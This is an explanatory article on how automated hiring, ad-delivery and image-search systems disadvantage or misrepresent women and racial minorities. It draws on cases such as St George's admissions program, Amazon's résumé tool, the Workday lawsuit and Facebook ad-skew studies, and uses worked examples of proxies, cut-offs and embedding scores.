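# Gender and race bias in automated screening: the harms it does and how to detect it

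## What is an automated selection system, and what harms can it do?

An automated selection system is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends people, or pictures of people, and so helps determine who is selected or seen. Employers use such systems to sort job applications. Search engines use them to choose which photographs appear for a word like "nurse", and online platforms use them to crop pictures and decide who sees an advertisement. Critics say these systems can harm women and racial minorities in two ways, by keeping opportunities from them and by showing users a false or insulting picture of them. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where a tool can do both with a single list of names.

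### From upload to shortlist

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a payroll manager and 200 people apply. Before the web form accepts one applicant's résumé, it asks her a few questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country. The form handles her answers using fixed rules that the employer wrote, without any statistics, and a "no" can end her application within a second.

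A parser then turns the document into a record by extracting the text and labeling parts of it as employer, job title, dates, degree or skill, usually with a statistical model trained on many earlier résumés. Parsing errors matter because the later steps often use only the record and ignore the original page. If the parser runs two columns together and drops the applicant's payroll certificate, those steps will assess her as if she didn't have one.

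Matching compares the record with the job posting. The simplest matchers count shared keywords. More flexible ones convert both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together when the texts have similar meanings, so "salary administration" can match "payroll" even though they share no words. An employer can also give both texts to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, which can return a score, a decision or a written assessment. Workday, a large American supplier of recruiting software, has two matching features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, and Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy.

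The comparison produces a score, which may be a number, a grade or a label such as "strong match". The score depends on how much weight each qualification gets, for example how far five years of experience make up for a missing degree. The employer may set these weights by hand, or a model may learn them from earlier applicants whom recruiters advanced or turned down. A score based on learned weights predicts what those recruiters would have done.

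How a system uses an applicant's score depends on its task. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, names classification and ranking as the two most common tasks. A classifier puts each applicant into a class, such as "advance" or "reject", and can assess each one separately. A ranker sorts the whole pool, so an applicant's place depends on who else applied. The same score might put her third this month and fortieth the next. A cut-off then turns the ranking into yes-or-no decisions, for instance by advancing the top ten. Screening tools can reject or advance candidates automatically, according to *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

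In the last step, the recruiter sees a ranked list of names with scores and perhaps a line or two of summary beside each. The people at the top get most of the recruiter's attention whether or not anybody hires them, which is why *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats matching as a ranking problem and not as a series of separate decisions. Even if the employer sets no cut-off, a recruiter who stops reading at the fifteenth name excludes everyone below it. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) examined 412 long lists from a résumé search engine and concluded that a ranking is more likely to count as fair the more of it the recruiter reads, and by its measure any order is fair if the recruiter reads to the end.

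Few of these steps are compulsory. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the features it wants, and that Workday itself makes no hiring decisions. So applicants can't tell from the vendor's name on a careers page what happened to their applications. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes a federal court describing the disputed function broadly, as the use of a recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". That could mean anything from reordering a list that a human reads in full to rejecting an application that no human has read.

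People sent more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every thirteen applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The figures come from plaintiffs suing Workday, who took them from a Workday witness's testimony. The total covers every application sent through the product, whether or not a matching feature scored it, so it doesn't measure how many people an algorithm judged. Still, a fault that affected one application in a hundred would affect more than three and a half million in a year. Single employers also receive more applications than a team of recruiters could read closely. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article, gives over 3 million applications for Google in 2024 and about 1 million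 for the consultancy McKinsey.

### Withholding and depicting

The two wrongs are usually called allocative harm and representational harm. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced the distinction in "The Problem With Bias", a paper they gave at SIGCIS's *Measure, Model, Mix* (2017), a conference of historians of computing in Philadelphia. Crawford presented it to a much larger audience later that year in *The Trouble with Bias*, her keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of her complaints, in the keynote's abstract, was that the definition of bias changes with the discipline. A statistician may use the word to mean an estimation error, while a lawyer may use it to mean a prejudiced judgment. Asking what harm a system does, and to whom, avoids some of that confusion.

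An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as an interview, from people because of their group. Crawford's hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms arise when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", as Crawford put it in a talk quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Systems do this by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, and Crawford said it can happen even when nobody loses a resource. According to Packt Hub's summary of the talk, allocative harms happen at a definite moment and are easy to count, while representational harms affect attitudes slowly and diffusely and are hard to formalise.

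US discrimination law instead distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. The Workday case is proceeding on this second theory. Lawyers also use the term adverse impact for the statistical part alone, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage.

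Selection software is prone to both harms because a shortlist determines who gets an interview and also shows the recruiter ten or so examples of a suitable candidate. In the payroll example, suppose 100 of the applicants are women and 100 are men, all equally qualified, but the software scores the same record a little lower under a woman's name. It shortlists eight men and two women, and the recruiter will interview all ten. The selection rate is 8 percent for men and 2 percent for women, so women have lost interviews. The recruiter has also seen mostly men presented as suitable payroll managers, and will see the same pattern with the next vacancy.

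The two harms do not always occur together. If the software can see names and other signs of gender but the recruiter cannot, the recruiter's screen shows only ten numbered records. The same women still lose the same interviews, but nothing on the screen depicts anyone as a man or a woman. The harm is then only allocative, at least until the panel meets the ten candidates at their interviews.

In the reverse case, the names are restored and the software picks five men and five women, who all get interviews. Beside each name it prints a short summary. The men "lead" and "deliver", while the women, whose records list the same duties, are "warm" and "supportive". No woman has lost anything yet, but the summaries portray women as a group as helpers. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives a similar example in which a lender's software marks an applicant as a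 credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant gets the money, but if the label is wrong, it may lead them to think worse of themselves.

One harm often leads to the other. The interviewer who has read "warm and supportive" may then prefer a man for a job that involves managing people. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, describe a language model that can cause both harms. It repeats a stereotype by associating "computer scientist" with men, and if a university's hiring pipeline relies on it, it may misclassify women computer scientists as teachers and so exclude them.

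Some researchers have treated stereotypes in language software as a problem only because they might lose people jobs. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in such software. About 16 percent of them named an immediate representational harm together with a more distant allocative one, usually an imagined effect of stereotypes on résumé filtering. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The survey concluded that representational harms are bad in their own right and worth studying even if no one loses a job because of them. It also counts against treating a model's association of women with nursing as evidence, by itself, that a screening tool built on the model rejects women.

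Measures of allocation have since become common. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, counted 198 measures that signal allocative harm and 104 that signal representational harm. The two counts cover different literatures, so they don't show a trend. The review also classified measures by how each source paper framed them, and similar disparities between groups appeared under both types of harm.

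### Four ways to depict a group badly

"Depicts badly" is too vague to check a tool against. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides bad depiction into four types. The paper studies image tagging, in which software attaches words to photographs so that, for example, a blind user can hear what a picture shows, but the types also apply to résumés with little difficulty.

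Stereotyping means applying an over-generalised belief about a group. Some taggers, for example, label photographs of female doctors "nurse". More subtly, a system can stereotype without mislabelling anyone. If it tends to tag men with their professions and women with their looks, every tag can be accurate and the pattern can still suggest that work is what matters about men. The payroll summaries do the same if "warm" and "deliver" are true of each candidate they describe.

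A system demeans a group when its output suggests that the group deserves less respect. A notorious example is Google Photos, which tagged Black people as gorillas. A subtler example is tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume".

Erasing means failing to recognise a group or what belongs to it. An image tagger does this when it finds no "person" in a photograph of someone in a hijab, or when it describes a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street".

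Reifying a social group means treating it as natural and fixed. Software that sorts faces into male and female is built on the assumptions that there are two genders and that a person's face shows which one they are. A hiring tool that guesses gender from first names relies on much the same assumptions.

Katzman and colleagues treat all four as harms to a group's standing, and so to every member, including people the system never processed. They treat assigning a person to a category without giving that person a say as a separate wrong, because it falls on individuals. A companion paper, *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), counts this denial of self-identification as a fifth type. Remedies for one type can also make another worse. For example, deleting every tag that names a social group stops the software from reifying groups but also erases them.

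Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, think that lists of this kind fail to separate what a system does from the effects that follow. To separate them, they use the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three layers of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order. The illocution is what the speaker does in uttering them, which here is making a request. The perlocution is whatever happens as a result, such as someone passing the salt. Because software has no intentions, Corvi and her colleagues locate the meaning of its output in how human readers interpret it.

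On this account stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are illocutions, things done with words:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and makes the shared trait a mark of truly belonging. Flattering and neutral stereotypes count too.
- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart, without turning the trait into a test of membership.
- Erasing flattens differences that matter socially, for example by denying that a group exists.

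The harm itself is a perlocution, an effect of the speech act. Corvi and colleagues call it entrenchment, the further cementing of a harmful social hierarchy, and hold that it occurs as soon as the system produces the output. Reifying and the denial of self-identification are reclassified as consequences of acts rather than acts themselves. Allocative harm is defined in a parallel way. A system that controls access to jobs can *enact* a hierarchy by distributing opportunities in line with it, even when a human reviewer makes the final decision.

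The scheme is tidy, and it suits written assessments, which an auditor can check sentence by sentence, better than a bare shortlist. The shortlist of eight men and two women contained no stereotyping sentences, and the pattern shows only in the proportions. Corvi and her co-authors acknowledge that they look for particular utterances and would need to adapt their account somewhat to deal with distributions. Katzman and her co-authors already compare distributions as one of their methods, so their looser scheme is more useful for a ranked list.

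### Whether thoughts and feelings count

Chien and Danks object to nearly all existing definitions. They call every definition in their survey "behaviorist" except the denial of self-identification, meaning that the others refer to observable conduct and leave out what goes on in people's minds. They argue that using such definitions means assuming that people believe the negative associations they meet without reasoning about them, and that it leaves unclear whether an output causes inequality or merely reflects it. In their view, these definitions also count as harmful some associations that may be harmless or even useful. For example, a model that rates less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and the description could help someone design better policy.

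One proposal is to count changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may lead to harm. A man may stop considering nursing, or a woman may feel more anxious about an interview. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many such states. The harm can be too small to notice in one person but large in total, as when thousands of women each become slightly less likely to apply for a certain kind of job. An audit of shortlists would miss this, since the women who don't apply never enter the pool.

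Corvi and colleagues answer that the proposal catalogues effects on people, while their own taxonomy catalogues system behaviours, and that the two complement each other. Fazelpour and Magnani disagree more sharply. They argue that a representational harm occurs whether or not any effect follows, because the group has an interest in a portrayal that reflects its standing and worth. They also take the psychological effects seriously, but use a separate term, "aspirational harm", for the narrowing of what people can imagine becoming. Even an accurate and complimentary portrayal can cause this harm, as when a system always shows women in nurturing roles.

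The dispute concerns cases such as a recruiter who reads a demeaning summary, thinks it stupid and forgets it. If the harm lies in changing minds, the summary did little or none, but if the portrayal is itself the harm, it was complete when the summary appeared on the screen. The second view fits how people ordinarily talk about insults, and it lets an auditor work from the software's output alone. But Chien and Danks have the stronger argument about evidence. Fazelpour and Magnani themselves cite research in which disparities in a system's portrayals did not reliably predict what people came to believe, because much depended on who they were and what attitudes they already held. Counting skewed summaries therefore shows how a tool depicts women, but finding out whether recruiters believe the depiction requires studying recruiters.

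## How does a system come to disadvantage a group without being told to?

A selection system can disadvantage women or a racial minority even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. This happens most simply when its makers build it to imitate the past decisions of prejudiced people. A London medical school built such a program around 1980. Because the program scored applicants in points, investigators could later see how much a foreign name counted against an applicant.

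### Copying earlier decisions

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, was one of the assessors who read its applications. The school turned down about three quarters of applicants on paper and made offers to some 70 percent of those it interviewed, so most rejections came before the interview. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Franglen studied his colleagues' choices and his own, then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently than a panel of assessors did. In 1979 the school graded applications both ways, and the program agreed with the humans 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 it did all the first-round screening.

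*A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial, reports that the program inferred race from surname and place of birth because the application form didn't ask about it. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could bring a penalty of 15 points, and being a woman brought a penalty of 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, saw the effect by accident in November 1986, when he passed an administrator processing applications and asked him to change one candidate's details. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that the candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. High scores evidently counted against applicants, and the 18-point gap equals the two penalties combined.

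Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the British regulator, which found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of the school's roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. A minister told Parliament in February 1988 that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988).

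Nobody at St George's seems to have decided to take 15 points off applicants with foreign names. When colleagues questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen answered that they came from past admissions and would barely affect the results. But the assessors who made those past decisions had favoured white men, and his rules reproduced their choices. The school then took the program's agreement with the assessors as proof that it worked, although a program that copied their prejudice would also agree with them closely.

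According to the editorial, the program had added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. That may be true of the totals, but the program also turned a preference that presumably varied between assessors into a fixed penalty, applied uniformly. St George's was probably no worse than its rivals, since 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at the Westminster Medical School. But its program left a table of penalties that a regulator could find, while schools that relied on their assessors' unwritten preferences had no such record.

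Franglen worked out his rules by hand, whereas Amazon tried from 2014 to have software learn the weights from past résumés. Five people familiar with the project, cited in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), said that Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. It learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

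By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't use others in the same way. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. It is unclear whether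 any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

Dastin blames the shortage of women in the data, but a shortage alone would produce this result only in some kinds of model. If Amazon had hired women and men at equal rates, a model that compared successful with unsuccessful applicants would have found no link between "women's" and failure, however few women applied. But a model that scored how closely a résumé resembled those of existing engineers would have marked the word down because it was rare. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, leans towards this second explanation for the penalty on the colleges, which presumably few Amazon engineers had attended. Dastin's sources don't settle which kind of model the team built.

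If a model learns its bias from past human judgments, collecting more of those judgments won't help. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a hypothetical developer who trains a model on human ratings of lab technician applicants and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. He adds many more women's résumés to the data, but the model doesn't improve because the new résumés come with the same skewed ratings.

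### Clues that stand in for gender

Deleting gender from the data before training is not enough, because other features carry the same information, as the word "women's" did at Amazon. Such a feature is called a proxy, and a small example shows how it can do damage even if it has nothing to do with ability.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied to a firm, which hired 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. A women's club appears on 40 percent of the women's résumés and none of the men's. The firm hired women with and without the club at the same rate, so its recruiters evidently ignored the club. The firm now trains a model on these records with gender removed. Since the applicants are otherwise alike, the model can use only the club. It divides applicants by whether they list the club and predicts each set's past hiring rate.

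The firm hired 80 of the 400 club members, or 20 percent. Among everyone else, it hired 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 600 women, for a total of 420 out of 1,600, or 26.25 percent.

| Applicants | Number | Hired in the past | Model's prediction | Passes a 25% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 26.25% | Yes |
| Women without the club | 600 | 120 (20%) | 26.25% | Yes |
| Women with the club | 400 | 80 (20%) | 20% | No |

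If the firm advances everyone with a prediction of at least 25 percent, all the men pass, 600 women pass and every club member fails. A common measure of disparity is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, it was 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, under the recruiters and is 0.60/1.00, or 0.60, under the model. So women fare worse relative to men than they did before, although the model was never given anyone's gender.

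Club membership looks like a bad sign only because the non-members include all the men. Members did no worse than other women. The prediction isn't wrong if the aim is to forecast what those recruiters would have done. Most of the harm comes from the cut-off. The average prediction is 23.75 percent for women and 26.25 percent for men, a ratio of 0.90, which is a smaller gap than the old one. But the cut-off accepts one set of résumés and rejects another when their predictions differ by about six points. Limiting interviews to 500 people, drawn at random from the 1,600 who tie at the top, still leaves the ratio at 0.60.

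Hiding gender from the model helped some of the women. With a gender field, the model would have predicted 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, and the same cut-off would have rejected every woman. Without it, 600 women get the same prediction as the men, and the other 400 bear the whole penalty. Removing the club as well would leave the model with no way to distinguish between applicants, so it would predict 25 percent for everyone, and everyone would pass.

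Real résumés contain many more clues to an applicant's group than membership of one club. After Amazon corrected its tool's treatment of the word "women's", the résumés still contained verbs that hinted at gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites work by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which numerical representations of professional biographies still encoded gender. Language models can also infer a good deal about people's backgrounds from anonymised résumés. Many proxies are also useful to employers. An unbroken work history is evidence of experience, but it also partly reflects who stayed home with the children, so an employer who deletes it loses both kinds of information.

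### Poor measurement and thin data

A model can disadvantage a group without copying a prejudiced recruiter if it measures that group less accurately than another. American courts have used the COMPAS program to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Suresh and Guttag explain that models of this kind often use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Police watch minority communities more closely, so two people who commit the same offences can have different numbers of arrests, which the software treats as a difference in conduct. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was more likely to label Black defendants high-risk.

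Employers run the same risk whenever they measure something easy in place of something hard. If a company judges factory workers by the errors its inspectors find, the site with the most inspections will seem to have the worst workers. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees made roughly this kind of allegation in a lawsuit. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports their claim that the company used AI systems and keystroke monitoring in its layoffs, which fell disproportionately on people with disabilities and people who had taken medical or parental leave. *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' explanation that the software scored people on leave lower because it had less activity to measure. If the plaintiffs are right, the system treated absence as poor work, and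 the harm would fall mainly on women wherever women take most of the parental leave.

A model can also disadvantage a group because the training data contains few examples of it. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples, and a group that makes up 5 percent of them contributes only a small part of that total, so the model can be badly wrong about the group and still look accurate overall. Small numbers also make estimates unstable. The prediction for club members was based on 400 women. If it had been based on only ten, two of whom were hired, one more hire would have raised the prediction from 20 percent to 30 and put every club member over the cut-off. Many learning methods guard against such flukes by discounting rare features. This is sensible on average, but it also means that applicants get little credit for attending an excellent college if few past applicants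 went there.

The clearest cases come from image software. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, took about 45 percent of its pictures from the United States and 2.1 percent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. They also discuss commercial face-analysis tools that performed far worse on dark-skinned women than on other people. Developers had missed this partly because dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 percent of the images in one common test set and 4.4 percent in another. A tool could fail on every dark-skinned woman in the second set and still score above 95 percent.

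More data does help when a group is underrepresented. Suresh and Guttag pair their lab-technician example with one about a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on too few of them. The model improves when she adds more women's records. Adding records would not help with the arrests or the keystrokes, because the new records would contain the same distortion.

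### Clicks and cost

An advertising platform doesn't try to judge who would be good at a job, but it does determine who hears about the vacancy. Each time Facebook has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

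total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a lumber company bids a dollar a click, the quality score is zero, and the platform predicts that 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women will click. The company's ad is then worth 3 cents in an auction for a man and 2 cents in an auction for a woman. If the best competing ad is worth 2.5 cents in both, the lumber company wins every auction for men and none for women, even though it targeted both. As with the club, a small difference in the predictions completely excludes one group.

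Cost can skew who sees an advertisement even if the platform predicts the same interest from everyone. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers bid for them, and a cheap campaign will miss them. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The campaign was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it because women were more expensive to reach.

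Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to separate the effect of cost from the effect of content. To test cost, they targeted one advertisement at the same audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people it reached were more than 55 percent male on the smallest budgets and less than 45 percent male on the largest. To test content, they held the budget fixed and advertised bodybuilding and cosmetics without targeting either sex. On average, the bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was more than 75 percent male, and the cosmetics advertisement reached one that was more than 90 percent female. The picture in the advertisement accounted for most of the difference.

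The skew was there from the start of each run, so the platform was probably not just following users' clicks. Ali and colleagues then made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square while the file still held the image. Among US users in general, invisible pictures that were stereotypically masculine reached an audience about 60 percent male, and stereotypically feminine ones reached an audience about 45 percent male, much the same as the visible versions. Since people couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself and predicted who would like them.

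Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of work on Facebook to the same audience for 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and five stock photographs for each job. More than 90 percent of the users shown the lumber advertisements were men, and more than 70 percent were white. For the janitor advertisements, more than 65 percent were women and more than 75 percent were Black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers uploaded North Carolina voter lists, with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and inferred race from location. All the advertisements faced the same competition for the same people, so cost can't explain why their audiences differed. The sizes of the gaps are less informative, because the researchers chose the words and pictures and asked Facebook to maximise clicks. They don't present the gaps as typical of job advertising.

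The skew may persist because the platform's predictions are right. If fewer women click on lumber jobs, showing those jobs to men yields more clicks per dollar. Corpus and Koenecke cite an analysis by Baumann and colleagues in which forcing equal delivery would hurt performance even with a perfect predictor. But the skew can still keep women who want to work in lumber from seeing the vacancies, and a tendency to click on a job ad isn't a qualification for the job.

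Under a 2022 settlement with the US government over housing advertisements, Facebook's owner, Meta, built a system that measures who sees each advertisement and adjusts the bids to bring that audience closer to the eligible one. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without the system and found that it narrowed the skew, but that each advertisement reached fewer people and cost more per person. The Justice Department said court oversight of the system would run until June 27, 2026.

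European regulators have objected to the job advertisements in particular. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's Defender of Rights found indirect sex discrimination that October, a ruling Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The French body gave the company three months to act (HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

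The problem occurs on Google as well as Facebook. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised a website for entrepreneurs through Google Search and wanted an audience split evenly between men and women. The agency's 2024 campaigns consistently favoured users whom Google had labelled male.

### No evidence about the people turned away

Any of these faults can last, because a system gets no further data on the people it rejects. Suppose that a year later, the firm in the women's club example receives another 2,000 applications in the same proportions. The model rejects all 400 club members, and the firm retrains it on both years' records. If the records mark those women as "not hired", the club's hiring rate drops to 80 out of 800, or 10 percent, because the model's own rejections now count as evidence against them. If the firm leaves out people it never interviewed, the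 predicted rate stays at 20 percent permanently, however well the club's members would have done the job. Employers tend to notice the opposite mistake, because they see a weak candidate they hired do the job badly.

St George's was in much this position once the program did all the first-round screening. Applicants it rejected had no interview and sat no exams at the school, so the school had no results that could show their scores were wrong. The school looked again only after a regulator's inquiry, and then offered places to three people it had turned down.

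Extra scrutiny can produce a loop as well. In Suresh and Guttag's factory example, inspectors find more errors at the site they inspect heavily, which seems to justify inspecting it even more. Advertising has a similar loop. A woman who never sees the lumber vacancy can't click on it, so she can't correct the prediction that she wouldn't. A hiring firm can break the loop by interviewing a few people chosen at random from below the cut-off, though it expects to waste some of those interviews.

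### Scores from text models

Many newer tools rely on a model trained on huge amounts of general text rather than on an employer's past decisions. The model can learn what that text associates with men, women or particular names, and those associations can affect applicants' scores.

An embedding model turns a job posting and a résumé into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The match score is usually their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give 0. The applicant's name and clubs are encoded in the same vector as her work experience, so they can affect the score too.

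Suppose a system represents each text with just two numbers, the first for engineering content and the second for association with men (positive) or women (negative). If the training text mostly linked engineering with men, a posting for an engineer might come out as (4, 1). A man's résumé at (4, 1) scores 1.00 against it. The same résumé under a woman's name, at (4, −1), scores 15/17, or 0.88. A man with half the engineering content, at (2, 1), scores 0.98 and ranks above her. For a nursing post the second number would probably be negative, and a woman's name would raise the score. Real systems use lists of hundreds of numbers or more, none labeled "gender", so nobody can simply find the gender entry and delete it.

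A well-known study by Caliskan and colleagues, cited by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, found that word embeddings associated men's names with careers and women's names with family. This finding doesn't establish how much such associations affect a ranking, since a long résumé contains much more than a name.

An instructed language model, which answers a written request, instead produces its verdict by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Kitahara and Yamaguchi told six small models to act as a professional recruiter and return a whole-number score from 1 to 10. At the setting they used, a model always outputs the most probable continuation. Suppose it gives "8" a probability of 51 percent and "7" a probability of 49 percent for one résumé. If changing the name moves two percentage points from "8" to "7", the score falls from 8 to 7. If "8" had started at 90 percent, the same shift would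 not have changed the score, so a slight association affects scores mainly in borderline cases.

The wording of the posting can matter too. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the six models recommended women less strongly for postings full of words like "competitive" and "decisive". The job titles also changed with the wording, from ones like "Patient Care Coordinator" to ones like "Senior Sales Strategist", so some of the effect may come from the jobs rather than the wording.

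After an instruction-following model has learned from general text, its developers tune it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, partly to stop it repeating stereotypes. That tuning might teach it to ignore names. It might also teach it to speak well of women and minorities, which could raise their scores in a screening task. If the general text lowered a woman's score for an engineering job by 0.3 and the tuning raised it by 0.5, she would score 0.2 higher than a man with the same résumé. A different job or a reworded prompt could reverse the order. Audits have found name effects in both directions, but that doesn't prove that tuning is the cause. The direct test would be to give the same résumés to one model before and after tuning, though the untuned version often follows instructions poorly, which makes its scores hard to compare.

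## How do search results and candidate write-ups misrepresent people?

A system's associations can shape the pictures it selects and the sentences it writes, even when they don't change anyone's score. Image searches for occupations have tended to show a smaller share of women than actually do the work, and to show them as younger or less professional than the men. Language models also describe the same candidate differently when the name changes. These differences are mostly small, and some of the most quotable ones come from wording that researchers put into the résumés.

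### Pictures of people at work

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) made the best-known early comparison of image results with labour statistics, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations and paid three people per picture to label the men and women in it. They dropped occupations whose pictures were ambiguous or irrelevant, such as "firefighter", because many of the results were dark silhouettes in uniform, and "dishwasher", because most were machines. That left 45 occupations to compare with US government figures.

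The share of women in the pictures was fairly close to their share of the real workforce, but slightly low. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the study's model predicted that about 45 percent of the pictures would show women (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48). The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, so that mostly male jobs looked even more male, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Both tendencies reduce women's share of the pictures for mostly male jobs, while for mostly female jobs they roughly cancel out.

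The counts did not measure how the pictures portrayed people. Many of the women in the construction results were sexualised caricatures and almost certainly not construction workers. When Kay and colleagues had people rate the pictures, those showing the usual gender for an occupation were rated as looking more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. The ratings can't show whether the pictures of the other gender were really worse or the raters were prejudiced against them.

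To see what viewers came to believe, the researchers asked people what share of workers in an occupation were women, waited two weeks, showed them eight pictures with a manipulated mix of men and women, and asked again. With every quantity in percent, the average answer followed this equation:

new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × old estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first said 30 percent would on average say about 31.5 percent after seeing eight pictures of men and 38.5 percent after seeing eight pictures of women, so the largest possible change in the pictures moved the estimate by seven points. People's first estimates had followed the labour statistics quite well, which probably limited the pictures' effect. People answered the second question straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect fades or builds up over years of searching.

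The Pew Research Center later compared image results for more than 100 occupations with labour statistics and checked the order of the pictures. According to Valley News, the first man typically appeared in the second image, while the first woman often didn't appear until the fourth. A user who glances only at the top of the page therefore sees a higher share of men than the full results contain.

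For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for the word "person" rather than for occupations, according to Reynolds (2022) in *Online search algorithms reflect – and perpetuate – gender bias*. They searched in the main language of each of 52 countries, and the first 100 results contained more men in countries with greater gender inequality, according to ThePrint. This correlation doesn't show that the search engine made the imbalance worse, because websites in less equal countries may contain more pictures of men, and a representative sample of those pictures would too.

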